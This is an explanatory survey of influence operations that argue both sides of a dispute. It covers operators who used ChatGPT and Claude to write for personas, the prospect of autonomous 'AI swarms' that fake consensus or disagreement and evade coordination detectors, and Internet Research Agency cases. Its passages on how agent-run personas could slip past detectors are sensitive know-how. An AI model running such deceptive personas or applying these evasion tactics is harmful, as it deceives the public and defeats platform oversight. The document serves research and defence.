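# Language model agents running coordinated influence on opposing sides of a debate

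## What it means to run both sides of a debate

In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of China-origin accounts whose operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts about American tariffs. Some posts defended the tariffs and others attacked them, and according to OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025) the operators often wrote for opposing political camps within a single session. The operators published the posts on X and Bluesky under invented identities.

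In a two-sided influence operation, one hidden operator runs accounts or outlets that argue opposing positions in the same dispute. Such operations are older than language models. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, posed as both left-wing and right-wing Americans around the 2016 presidential election.

### Basic terms

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind it. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) similarly defines it as "covert or deceptive" efforts to influence a target audience, regardless of whether the message is true or who sends it. Operations that argue both sides of a debate need a definition this broad, because a post for or against tariffs is an opinion, which a fact-checker can do little to verify, and its sender may be a government, a party or a marketing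 firm.

The operator speaks through personas, which are invented people with a name, a picture, a history and opinions. Personas used to have little detail, but Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network whose fictitious analysts and journalists had AI-generated portraits, face-to-camera videos showing the same faces, and research papers under their names. An organic account, by contrast, is one that a real person runs on their own behalf.

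Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls networks of such accounts coordinated inauthentic behavior, or CIB. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, reserves the term for sophisticated deception that centers on false identities and whose operators actively try to evade detection or look authentic. An earlier version also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate, but Meta has dropped that condition, so a network can now qualify without any political aim.

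The policy applies regardless of what the accounts post. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) explained that most of what these campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech if real people shared it. Coordination alone cannot be the offence either, because ordinary campaigns often ask their supporters to post together, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* notes, citing the communication researcher Shannon McGregor. The offence is therefore the use of fake identities. A moderator who reads only the content of a two-sided operation finds two ordinary opinions, so to justify a takedown, the removal of the whole network, the moderator has to show that the same people are behind both.

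### Four arrangements that look alike

At least four arrangements can put fake accounts on both sides of a dispute, so finding such accounts does not prove that one operator wants the dispute to get worse.

In the simplest case, a single operator inflames a dispute from both sides. *Paths to Influence* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) describes the Internet Research Agency doing this with left-wing and right-wing personas that both took extreme positions and attacked centrists and institutions.

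A firm that sells covert influence, a trade known as influence-for-hire, may also work for clients who want opposite things. This is plausible but hard to document. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to an operation in Israel that it judged to be working for several distinct clients. The operation's content was partisan in Togo and Gabon, anti-government in Iran and Angola, and anti-immigrant in France, Britain and Australia. Meta's description does not suggest that any of these clients were opponents. The case does show that one firm can run many unrelated campaigns with the same methods, an ability it would need to serve both sides of a debate.

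In the third arrangement, infiltration, the operator has one position and poses as the other side to get into its community. In October 2020 Facebook banned Rally Forge, a marketing firm that ran fake accounts for the conservative group Turning Point USA. The accounts praised Donald Trump, but some had posed as left-leaning in 2018, according to CNN's *Facebook bans company it says ran fake accounts for conservative group*. Linvill and Warren recount a similar case from 2021, in which a Chinese state operation attached the hashtag #StopAsianHate to tens of thousands of posts attacking Li-Meng Yan, a virologist who had said that the Covid-19 virus came from a Chinese laboratory. The operators held only one position on Yan and used the hashtag to reach the anti-racism movement's audience.

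Finally, two unconnected operators may encounter each other. In December 2020 Facebook took down rival networks aimed at the Central African Republic, one associated with the French military and one with Russia. *More-Troll Kombat*, by Graphika and Stanford, traces the two side by side. Their fake accounts befriended one another, commented on one another's posts and accused the other side of being fake. *Troll Crackdown Exposes France Russia Rivalry in Africa*, in The Moscow Times, quotes Facebook's investigators as saying they had never before seen two campaigns engage like this. Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, told reporters that the two efforts "end up looking sort of the same", according to Daily Sabah.

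An outsider reading the posts would struggle to tell these cases apart. An investigator with access to logins, payments or prompts could look for the following.

| Arrangement | Accounts, devices and working hours | Money and orders | What the accounts do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, both ends | The same staff and machines serve both sides, sometimes in one session | One payer, one brief | Both sets go after moderates; neither works toward a result |
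| One firm, opposed clients | Tools overlap, but staff keep the clients' work apart | Two payers, two briefs | Each set pushes for a concrete win |
| Infiltration | One pool of accounts, with no sincere effort on the borrowed side | One payer with a known side | The accounts first agree with the community, then steer it |
| Two unrelated operators | Little overlap | Two payers with no link | Each set may try to expose the other |

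Shared infrastructure, the first column of evidence, is the easiest to collect and to misread. Jacob Wallis, writing in the Carnegie Endowment collection by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), examined 940 accounts that Twitter had attributed to the Chinese state. They claimed to be in many countries but posted during Beijing office hours, a good sign of common control. Yet some had earlier advertised Indonesian IT support, and Wallis's team concluded that someone acting for the Chinese government had probably bought them on the influence-for-hire market. Opponents who buy from the same seller will own accounts with a shared history. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan that it believes someone was ageing for later use, and two Russian campaigns that had outsourced work to the same contractor. Shared infrastructure therefore shows at least a shared supplier. To show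 a shared purpose, an investigator needs evidence of who gave the orders or paid for the work, or failing that, evidence that the same person wrote for both sides.

### Why an operator would argue both sides

The obvious motive for running both sides is to deepen a division. OpenAI interpreted the tariff posts as an attempt to exploit existing divisions without promoting a particular ideology. *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an earlier case in which Russian trolls spread both pro- and anti-vaccination arguments.

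One might expect such an operator to post equally on each side. A model from Linvill and Warren suggests something slightly different. They treat ideas as competitors for attention: each idea *i* has a strength *s<sub>i</sub>*, and its prominence is its share of the total,

*z<sub>i</sub>* = *s<sub>i</sub>* / (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s<sub>N</sub>*).

Suppose two hostile camps have a strength of 1 each and the moderate position has 2, so moderates hold half of the attention. An operator who adds 1 to each camp cuts the moderate share to 2/6, or a third. Adding 2 to a single camp would cut it just as far. But in the model, each further unit of effort behind an idea adds less strength than the one before, so a fixed budget adds more strength in total when it is split between two ideas. The operator divides the budget evenly if both camps respond equally well. Otherwise, the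 operator spends more on the camp that responds better, until the last dollar spent on each camp adds the same amount of strength.

A campaign meant only to divide people can still focus more on one side. *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* summarises earlier research which found that conservative users re-shared the Russian trolls' content about 30 times as often as liberal users did. That gap may partly reflect how much material the trolls aimed at each group, but such a difference in response would draw an operator toward one side even if the operator had no preference for its views.

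An operator may also run both sides to build audiences for later use. A network that worked from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, ran patriotic advertisements with no political content to attract real followers, then showed them pro-Russian material. Its Pages had about 184,200 followers when Meta removed them. An operator building audiences this way in both camps would probably spend months posting whatever each camp likes, with little argument in it. The balance between the sides would not indicate the operator's aim until the operator started using the audiences, when the balance should change abruptly.

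An operator who wants to discredit a debate has less need to persuade anyone. Before the 2022 Beijing Olympics, activists used the hashtag #GenocideGames to discuss the treatment of the Uyghurs. China-linked accounts flooded it with tens of thousands of posts, many on unrelated subjects, so that people looking for the discussion would find junk. Linvill and Warren think the accounts may have been crude on purpose, to get Twitter's systems to suppress the hashtag. An operator with this motive can be expected to post in large volume, with little regard for balance between the sides, and to produce a good deal of material that takes no side. If it does argue both sides, its clumsiest posts will probably be on the side it wants to embarrass.

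Money can also determine how an operator divides its posts between the two sides. Wallis describes content farms in Albania, Kosovo and North Macedonia that ran nationalist and often Islamophobic Facebook pages during Australia's 2019 election to send readers to websites full of advertisements. A business like this will post more for the side that draws more clicks, and may post nothing for the other. A firm that sells engagement to clients will instead divide its posts in proportion to what clients pay for each side.

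The last motive, testing, is the least documented. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect automated campaigns to run very large numbers of small experiments and spread whatever works. An operator testing arguments would start with similar numbers of matched posts on each side, then drop the arguments that did poorly. In its first week, the operation would look just like an attempt to divide people by promoting both sides equally.

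A single count of posts for and against rarely shows why an operator is posting on both sides. How the count changes over time is more useful, since an early balance that later breaks down suggests the operator was testing messages or building an audience, while one that lasts for months suggests an aim to divide people. OpenAI's interpretation of the tariff network is plausible on this basis, but it relies on what the operators asked ChatGPT to write and on how earlier operations behaved. Operators testing which tariff message spreads further could have produced similar ChatGPT sessions.

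### The Breakout Scale

Investigators usually describe an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, first published in 2020. The scale is based on how many communities see the content and how many platforms it appears on. A community is any self-defined group of like-minded people who share a source of news or content, such as a Facebook group or a local paper's readers. Nimmo's essay in the collection by Jackson and colleagues gives these categories and examples.

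| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that retweet only each other |
| Two | Several platforms without leaving the original community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that put forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums to almost no response |
| Three | Several platforms, with several communities sharing the content on each | The pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in four places picked it up |
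| Four | Mainstream media repeat the content uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two Internet Research Agency tweets |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presenting documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
| Six | It causes a real-world effect, or credibly threatens to | An operation that calls two hostile groups to protest at the same time and place |

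The example for Category Six is a two-sided operation that is dangerous because it brings the two audiences together. Running both sides also affects scores at the low end of the scale. An operation that reaches both camps on one platform starts at Category Two because it has reached two communities. A one-sided operation with the same number of readers might be in Category One, so a slightly higher score doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience.

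OpenAI rated the tariff network Category Two, and most of the network's posts on X drew few or no likes. In October 2026 the company gave a Category Five rating to a Russian operation that ran a fake think tank in Latin America, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

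Nimmo designed the scale to compare the potential impact of operations while an investigation is under way. It does not measure whether anyone changed their mind, and it gives higher scores to operations that go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale therefore misses operations that work by forming relationships inside a community, and quotes a similar warning from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Audience-building and testing would both score low while they were going well.

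### Agents, bots and drafting tools

A scripted bot follows rules that someone wrote in advance. It reposts a message at nine o'clock or likes whatever a particular account publishes, regardless of how people react. At the other extreme, a person uses a chatbot only to word the posts, and still picks the persona and the conversation, decides whether each reply is worth sending, and pastes it in.

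A language model agent takes over some of those decisions. It is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. An agent running a persona would read a thread, look up what the persona has said before, and decide whether to comment, like or stay out. If it comments, it would write and store the comment, then take the responses into account next time. Anthropic documented an early case in 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Chatbot Used for Automated Political Messaging*, an operation used Claude to write for more than 100 personas and to decide when each should comment on, like or share real users' posts.

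Between drafting and full autonomy lies a good deal of middle ground. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, divide it into four levels:

1. People use a model to write, translate or vary messages.
2. Many personas keep distinct identities and push aligned content, but people still direct most of what they do.
3. Agents respond to engagement, change their messages or targets, and coordinate across accounts with less supervision.
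4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute the work among themselves.

An operation does not move up this ladder by producing more AI-written text or using more accounts. The tariff network belongs on the first or second level, since its operators asked ChatGPT for comments, logos and good posting times and, as far as OpenAI reported, ran the accounts themselves. The commercial network in Israel went further in one respect by connecting an AI service directly to clusters of fake accounts that commented automatically and in context. Every influence network in Meta's August 2026 report used generative AI in some form, but Meta had not yet seen agents that plan and adapt used "extensively at scale" by hostile actors. Two months later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues likewise found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale,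 and expected mixed teams of people and models to come first.

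## Three views of what language model agents change

Influence operations now use language models routinely. People who study these operations mostly accept this but disagree about how much it changes. Some researchers expect agents to create a new kind of threat that existing defences are not suited to. Meta, which removes networks of fake accounts from its own platforms, thinks the models make influence operations cheaper and faster, but that it can still handle them. A group of communication researchers thinks operators could always produce enough posts, and that their main difficulty has always been getting people to read and believe them.

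Most of this writing is about influence operations in general, so applying it to an operator who argues both sides often requires an extra inference.

### Agents change the kind of threat

The fullest case for this view is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in January 2026. In it, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

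1. keep persistent identities and memory;
2. coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content;
3. adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses;
4. need little human oversight;
5. can work across platforms.

Most of these features are old. A paid troll can keep up a persona for years, and a botnet (a group of automated accounts) runs with little supervision. But trolls need salaries, and botnets post repetitive messages. A swarm would combine a botnet's scale with a troll's variety and ability to respond.

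On Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the Internet Research Agency's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. In a 2025 draft, Schroeder and colleagues wrote that human labour, blunt messaging and slow iteration had limited the agency's reach, and that language models remove those limits. They were more careful in *Science*, where they do not claim that the agency failed entirely for technical reasons, and point out that it also wanted to spread distrust, which a study of votes could miss. That caution is justified, because if the 1% already liked this sort of material, a bigger operation might only have shown them more of it.

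The next premise is that people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Agents can post the same narrative in many unconnected communities and like one another's posts, so that it appears to have wide support. Schroeder and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus. *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), a summary from the University of British Columbia, describes it as "the illusion that everyone agrees". People then move toward what they think is the norm among their peers.

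A fake crowd also misleads people who care only about evidence, because a crowd's judgement is worth something only when its members judge independently. Suppose *n* people each estimate a quantity, with errors of variance *σ*² and a correlation of *ρ* between any two people's errors. The variance of their average is

*σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*].

With 100 independent people, *ρ* is zero and the variance falls to a hundredth of *σ*². With a correlation of 0.25, it falls only to about a quarter of *σ*², so the 100 opinions carry about as much information as four independent ones. If one operator wrote them all to the same brief, they carry only as much information as a single opinion. A reader who believes the personas are independent people will give their opinions far too much weight.

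The last premise is that agents can evade detection. Investigators usually find coordinated accounts by looking for similarity that chance would not produce, such as 500 accounts posting the same sentence within an hour. Agents can avoid that pattern because each persona can write its own posts in its community's slang and post on its own schedule. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that swarms can escape the detectors that caught "copy-paste" bots.

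That claim covers only older detectors. The same article recommends scanning platforms for improbable coordination, which can work only if swarms leave some trace. It also warns that attackers could train a swarm to imitate the statistics of a real grassroots campaign. Real campaigns are often sudden and coordinated, so a detector strict enough to catch the imitation might also flag real campaigns.

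Schroeder and colleagues expect the harms mainly where platforms reward engagement over authenticity, and think that people could reduce them by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified outlets.

### What the swarm argument implies for faked disagreement

The swarms in the *Science* article fake agreement, even "bipartisan" agreement. Its passage on "segmented realities" comes closest to describing a two-sided operation. In that passage, agents feed each community misleading information in its own idiom to keep groups apart and make agreement between them harder. Schroeder and colleagues do not discuss an operator who runs agents on both sides of one dispute. What follows is an inference from their premises.

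The same mechanism could work in both camps. Some agents would make a harder line look normal among a policy's supporters, while others did the same among its opponents. People would only need to believe that their own side agrees, not that everyone does.

Faking a dispute can also hide a real consensus. Suppose 100 people comment on a plan for a reservoir and 80 of them support it. An operator who adds 100 personas to each side changes the visible split from 80–20 to 180–120, or 60% to 40%. Adding more personas equally to both sides brings the split closer to even, whatever real people think. Making the question look open this way only takes a lot of accounts, whereas manufacturing a majority against the plan would require the operator to know which side was ahead and outnumber it.

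Some proposed defences would work poorly against a two-sided operation. According to the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, effective responses include detecting "statistically unlikely consensus". A detector that searched a whole debate for excessive agreement would miss such an operation. It might do better by examining each camp separately, because the personas within a camp still have to promote the same position.

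Exposure might not hurt the operator much either. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome being caught, because the news spreads confusion. Once a two-sided operation is exposed, each side can dismiss the other's supporters as fake, since some of them were.

A weakness of this inference is that if people follow the apparent majority, an even split gives them nothing to follow. A two-sided swarm should therefore convert few people in a thread that both camps read. It would more plausibly make readers overestimate how divided people are, or drive them out of the conversation. Pushing the camps further apart would probably require places where members of each camp mostly hear from their own side.

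### Defences hold, and agents change the degree

In its August 2026 report, Meta describes generative AI going from an occasional tactic of the best-resourced operators to a near-standard tool, with uses ranging from profile pictures to automated production of text, images and video. But Meta disputes that this has helped operators hide.

Meta argues that better-written posts don't protect an operator from its detectors, which use the behaviour of accounts and technical traces. The rest of an operation is harder to automate than the writing. Meta thinks that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks hold back influence operators much as they hold back ordinary companies that adopt AI. An operator still has to obtain accounts, run them from somewhere and often pay contractors. These activities leave signals that Meta considers "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI".

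Meta also says it found the networks in the report, despite their use of generative AI, through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. It adds that constant enforcement lowers the quality of campaigns. Doppelganger, a persistent Russian operation, keeps trying to buy advertisements, but Meta's systems typically block them before anyone sees them. The people behind it have also started smaller campaigns, including one whose Pages had about 1,300 followers when Meta removed it. Meta acknowledges that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them".

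The record covers only the networks that Meta found, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The case studies would read much the same whether Meta had caught 10 of 12 networks or 10 of 200. A company that searches for behavioural signals will also find that those signals led it to whatever it caught. To estimate how many networks it misses, Meta would need a separate source of cases, such as networks that outsiders discovered first or test networks that it planted itself.

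Even a defence that is effective at eventually finding networks can leave them time to build an audience. The Israeli influence-for-hire operation had about 248,000 Instagram followers when Meta removed it, although some of these may have been the operation's own fake accounts.

Meta's reasoning suggests that adding a second side makes an influence operation easier to detect. Posting opposing messages does not protect the operation under a policy that ignores content, and each extra account could leave a trace that leads to the others. Keeping the two sides fully separate would reduce this risk, but it would also lose much of the efficiency of running them together.

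Meta disagrees with Schroeder and colleagues partly about timing. It calls agents that plan and adapt a "qualitative shift" and thinks the defenders' present advantage is "real, but likely not indefinite". Some campaigns may already be testing that advantage. In September, the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported on campaigns in which hundreds of agents opened and ran their own fake accounts, though crudely.

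### Attention and persuasion are the real limits

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that demand determines how much misinformation people consume much more than supply does. False stories were already easy to make and find, and most people ignored them. A small, very active group consumed most of them. Its members had no special access to false stories but sought them out, and they tended to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. If they could already find as many false stories as they wanted, a machine that makes more would not meet any unmet demand.

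Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, returned to the subject after the 2024 elections, in which they think that factors such as politicians' own willingness to lie overshadowed AI. They break the fear of an AI flood into three premises:

1. AI will help people make misleading content more than it helps people make reliable content.
2. The misleading content will reach people and hold their attention.
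3. It will persuade them.

They grant the first premise for the sake of argument but call the second "the main bottleneck", because people have limited time and AI does not give them more.

Simon and Altay's conclusion requires that people choose what they read, not just that their attention is limited. Suppose someone reads 20 comments a day, drawn at random from a pool with 1,000 real comments. If the pool also holds ten fake ones, the reader will see a fake about once every five days. If it holds 1,000 fakes, the reader will see about ten a day without reading any more comments than before. Simon and Altay have evidence that people do choose. Most of the public gets its news from a handful of familiar sources, so posts by unknown accounts can multiply without reaching readers.

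This argument applies well to fake news sites but less well to comments, which appear under a familiar source's posts, where people see them without looking for them. Agents that reply to real users are therefore harder for the sceptics to dismiss than agents that publish articles.

Simon and Altay's evidence on persuasion comes mainly from political campaigns, which spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertisements alone during the 2024 American presidential election. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. According to Simon and Altay, people do update their beliefs when they meet new information, but the changes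 are usually small and seldom last.

Conversation may be different, since Simon and Altay accept that talking to a language model can change people's minds. But early evidence suggested to them that models do this by supplying facts and targeted counterarguments, which would make them less useful to liars. Newer experiments, such as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), weaken that argument. Simon and Altay also think it remains an open question whether people would have such conversations without being paid to take part.

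Renée DiResta, who analysed takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, holds a related position. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) grants that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. An older case shows that high output does not guarantee influence. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta describes six networks, three connected to China and three to Iran, that Twitter removed before the 2022 American midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) got no likes.

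A tweet without likes may still have been read. But the operators produced 700,000 tweets before ChatGPT existed, so they clearly did not lack output. Schroeder and colleagues could reply that the tweets failed because they were crude, and that agents that learned from the lack of engagement would have done better. Either poor content or an uninterested public would produce these figures, so they cannot be used to test that reply.

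The sceptics' argument also changes somewhat when agents produce opinions instead of falsehoods. Real partisans already supply plenty of opinion on both sides of most national disputes, so a fake second side would add little. Simon and Altay allow that AI content could matter more in "data voids", subjects on which little information circulates. A planning dispute in a small town might be one. The 2023 essay relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies, and it set aside as speculative the idea of chatbots that befriend people and later mislead them. An agent that maintains a persona inside a community for months comes close to that.

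Influence operations may not aim to persuade. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces new research by Linvill, Warren and others at Clemson University, who followed a Russian campaign's fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, through social media and into Google searches. According to this account, Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe. An operator with that goal doesn't need the third premise but still needs the second. Arguing both sides would suit the goal because an argument keeps people talking about a subject, whoever wins.

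### Where the views part

The three views differ on four questions about two-sided operations. Some of the answers below are extrapolations, especially those on cost, because people who hold these views discuss cost only for operations in general.

| Question | Agents change the kind of threat | Defences hold | Attention and persuasion are the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a second side cost? | Very little, since the same system can run personas with any opinion | Writing is cheap, but accounts, infrastructure and the risk of discovery grow with the network | Little, but writing was already cheap, so the saving changes few outcomes |
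| Can anyone see the network? | Detectors that look for copied text and shared timing will miss much of it | Yes, from behaviour and technical traces, for now | Perhaps, but a missed network with no audience does little harm |
| Is anyone moved? | Yes, where people mistake personas for peers | Enforcement keeps reach and impact down | Rarely, with possible exceptions where information is scarce |
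| Who is placed to look? | Platforms, but only under outside audit, because fake engagement can earn them money | Platforms that share signals with one another and with researchers | Researchers who can measure audiences as well as activity |

The dispute over cost depends on how much of an operator's budget goes to writing. If writing makes up 30% of the cost of running a persona, a model that writes for free makes the second side 30% cheaper, which is a useful but modest saving. If agents also open the accounts, maintain them and decide when to post, the saving could be several times larger. Evidence that a model can write both sides for pennies would therefore only partly settle the dispute, because it covers only the cost of writing.

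Schroeder and colleagues and Meta could both be right about detection. Schroeder and colleagues are mostly concerned with similarity in what accounts post and when, which outsiders can often observe. Meta also has technical indicators that it does not publish in full. A network might evade every test based on public data and still be obvious to the platform that hosts it. In that case, agents would leave almost no one except the platforms able to detect these operations.

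Whether a two-sided operation appears to influence anyone depends on what researchers measure. It could convince people that their neighbours are more extreme than they really are without changing anyone's vote or opinion on the issue. It could also keep the country talking about one subject at the expense of another. The advertising studies that Simon and Altay rely on mostly measure votes and turnout, so they provide only indirect evidence about either outcome.

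Who can investigate these operations matters more now because platforms share less than they did. DiResta explains that outside researchers lack a platform's login and device records but can follow an operation from one platform to another and check whether anyone paid attention. In 2026 X announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, of which about 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. It did not report how much engagement those 200 received. Linvill independently reconstructed some of the activity and found that the network had essentially no audience, but by then politicians were already citing the 200,000 figure as proof that China had manufactured opposition to data centers.

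## Human-run operations that worked both sides

The Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg company funded and directed by the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, ran the best-documented two-sided operation with human staff. In November 2017 Twitter gave Congress a list of 2,752 accounts it had traced to the agency, which let researchers look for those accounts in tweets they had already collected. The social media companies later gave the Senate fuller records. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* combines those records with a criminal indictment of the agency and press interviews with its former employees.

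The agency clearly ran accounts on both sides of American disputes. It is less clear how evenly it split its effort between the sides, and whether dividing Americans was a goal in itself.

### The Black Lives Matter dispute

Arif, Stewart and Starbird, three researchers at the University of Washington, were already studying how Americans argued on Twitter about Black Lives Matter, a movement against police violence towards Black people, and about the opposing slogans Blue Lives Matter and All Lives Matter. When Twitter's list of the agency's accounts came out, they recognised several from their data. *Acting the Part* (2018) reports their search for the rest.

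They started with 58.8 million tweets about shootings, collected between the end of 2015 and October 2016, and kept the 248,719 that contained one of the three slogans. From these they built a network of accounts linked by retweets. After they dropped accounts with only one link, 22,020 accounts and 58,698 retweets remained. An algorithm searched for groups of accounts whose retweets mostly circulated within the group, and put 92% of the accounts into two large clusters. The most common hashtag in people's profiles was #BlackLivesMatter in one cluster, while the most common ones in the other supported Donald Trump or gun rights.

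Of the 96 agency accounts in the tweets, 29 had enough links to appear in the two clusters, 22 on the left and 7 on the right. Two of the left-wing accounts, @BleepThePolice and @Crystal1Johnson, were among the ten most retweeted accounts in their whole cluster.

The agency's posts rarely crossed from one cluster to the other. *Examining Trolls and Polarization with a Retweet Network* (Stewart, Arif and Starbird, 2018) found that 86% of @BleepThePolice's 702 retweets came from the left-wing cluster and 0.4% from the right-wing one. For @SouthLoneStar, the agency's most retweeted account on the right, 95% came from the right and 0.9% from the left. The rest came from accounts outside both clusters.

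To see how the personas fitted in, Arif and colleagues read the accounts' tweets about the dispute, then recovered another 4,682 tweets and retweets from the Internet Archive, which had saved the accounts' pages before Twitter suspended them. They found four kinds of persona. Two were individuals, one a proud Black American from somewhere like Chicago or New Jersey and the other a proud white conservative, usually from Texas or elsewhere in the South. The other two were organisations, such as a news site about racial justice or a local Republican group.

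Much of what these personas posted contained no argument. The Black personas celebrated Black History Month, promoted Black-owned businesses and helped publicise missing people. The white conservative personas honoured veterans, marked Pearl Harbor Day and chatted about *The Walking Dead*. Accounts within a cluster retweeted and replied to one another, so that they looked like a group of friends. One account's website listed another persona as a staff writer, with an invented internship at a television station.

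Both sets of accounts took harsh positions on the dispute. The left-wing personas combined #BlackLivesMatter with hashtags describing the police as killers and bastards, while the right-wing ones called the movement hateful and blamed it for the deaths of officers. Both also attacked the mainstream media, which suggests that some of the operators' goals did not depend on which side they were playing.

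Arif and colleagues saw no direct exchanges between the agency's left-wing and right-wing accounts in their data. The operators joined two real communities that were already in conflict and tried to influence each one separately.

Arif and colleagues suggest that the personas also worked as caricatures, drawing sympathisers closer while repelling the other side. Opponents of Black Lives Matter were already calling it an anti-police hate group, and an account named @BleepThePolice seemed to confirm their view. The retweet figures offer little support for the idea that the personas repelled opponents, since opponents retweeted so few of the posts. But people seldom retweet something that disgusts them, so retweets are a poor measure of how many opponents saw the posts.

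A left-wing persona circulated animated images that supposedly showed a New York police officer sexually assaulting a Black teenager. After other users debunked them, a linked agency site disputed the corrections, and the persona eventually apologised for having been "furious and stoned". The hoax could anger people on the left until it was exposed, and then give people on the right a reason to distrust the movement. It is unknown whether the operators planned the second effect, and they may only have been trying to save a useful persona.

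The personas were convincing even to people who knew they were fake. Twitter's chief executive and at least one of the researchers had retweeted them. Arif and colleagues admit that they began to doubt Twitter's list while reading the left-wing accounts, whose values they largely shared. They asked one another to rerun parts of the analysis.

### Two rallies at one Islamic centre

In Houston, the agency brought its two audiences to the same street. Its Facebook page "Heart of Texas", which promoted Texan secession and posted anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim material, advertised a rally on 21 May 2016 outside an Islamic centre to "stop the Islamization of Texas". Another of its pages, "United Muslims of America", advertised a gathering across the road to "save Islamic Knowledge". RFE/RL's *U.S. Senator Says Russian Trolls Were Behind Competing Protests In Houston* reports that Richard Burr,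 the Republican who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, told a hearing in November 2017 that both pages were run from St. Petersburg.

People came to both events, and news organisations covered them. According to WPSU (2017), a public radio station in Pennsylvania, the advertising and social media campaign for the two rallies cost about $200 in total. That figure covers only the promotion of the two events by pages that already had followers, and the agency's staff had spent far more building up those pages.

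The confrontation could have become dangerous. Two weeks earlier, someone had written on the Heart of Texas rally page that the centre should be blown up, and others had agreed. The Houston chapter of the Council on American-Islamic Relations asked the FBI to investigate (CAIR, 2016). Facebook did not publicly disclose Russian activity on its platform until September 2017, so the people preparing for the rally had no obvious reason to suspect its organisers were abroad.

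The opposing Houston events are stronger evidence of deliberate two-sided work than the retweet network is. Two teams that never communicated could each have infiltrated one side of the Black Lives Matter dispute, but holding opposing events on the same day at the same place suggests that someone knew about both. An operator who only wanted to promote Texan secession would have had little reason to organise the counter-protest.

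The agency did something similar after Trump won the presidency. In November 2016 it organised one rally in New York to support him and another called "Trump is NOT my President". The Senate committee places the rallies in roughly the same period but does not describe a confrontation between them.

### Vaccine tweets and a network in Israel

The agency also argued both sides of a non-electoral issue, vaccination. Broniatowski and colleagues (2018), in *Weaponized Health Communication*, compared vaccine tweets from known Russian troll accounts, ordinary users and several kinds of bot between July 2014 and September 2017. They found that the trolls tweeted about vaccination at a higher rate than ordinary users did. Of the 253 tweets they read with #VaccinateUS, a hashtag linked to the agency, 43% supported vaccination, 38% opposed it and 19% were neutral.

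That works out to about 109 tweets for vaccines and 96 against. If a coin toss had decided each tweet's side, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in ten, so the numbers are consistent with an even effort. Accounts that spread malware and spam posted mostly against vaccines, so the balance was not a general feature of fake accounts.

The 253 tweets in the sample are a tiny fraction of the 10.4 million that the Senate committee counted from the agency. Some of its other tweets may have discussed vaccines without the hashtag, but the subject was clearly a sideline. A few employees trying out a hashtag could have produced the whole sample. The study is good evidence that the agency was willing to argue both sides, but it gives little reason to think that vaccines were important to the agency or that many people noticed the tweets.

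Iranian operators, like Russian ones, have taken several sides. Meta has described a network in Israel in which some personas backed Benjamin Netanyahu, others praised a rival further to the right, and others promoted protests against the government. Praising the rival and promoting protests could have served a single aim, since both can weaken a prime minister. The personas that backed Netanyahu fit that aim less well. They may have been there to deepen the conflict or to gain his supporters' trust before steering them elsewhere, but the positions alone are not enough to tell which.

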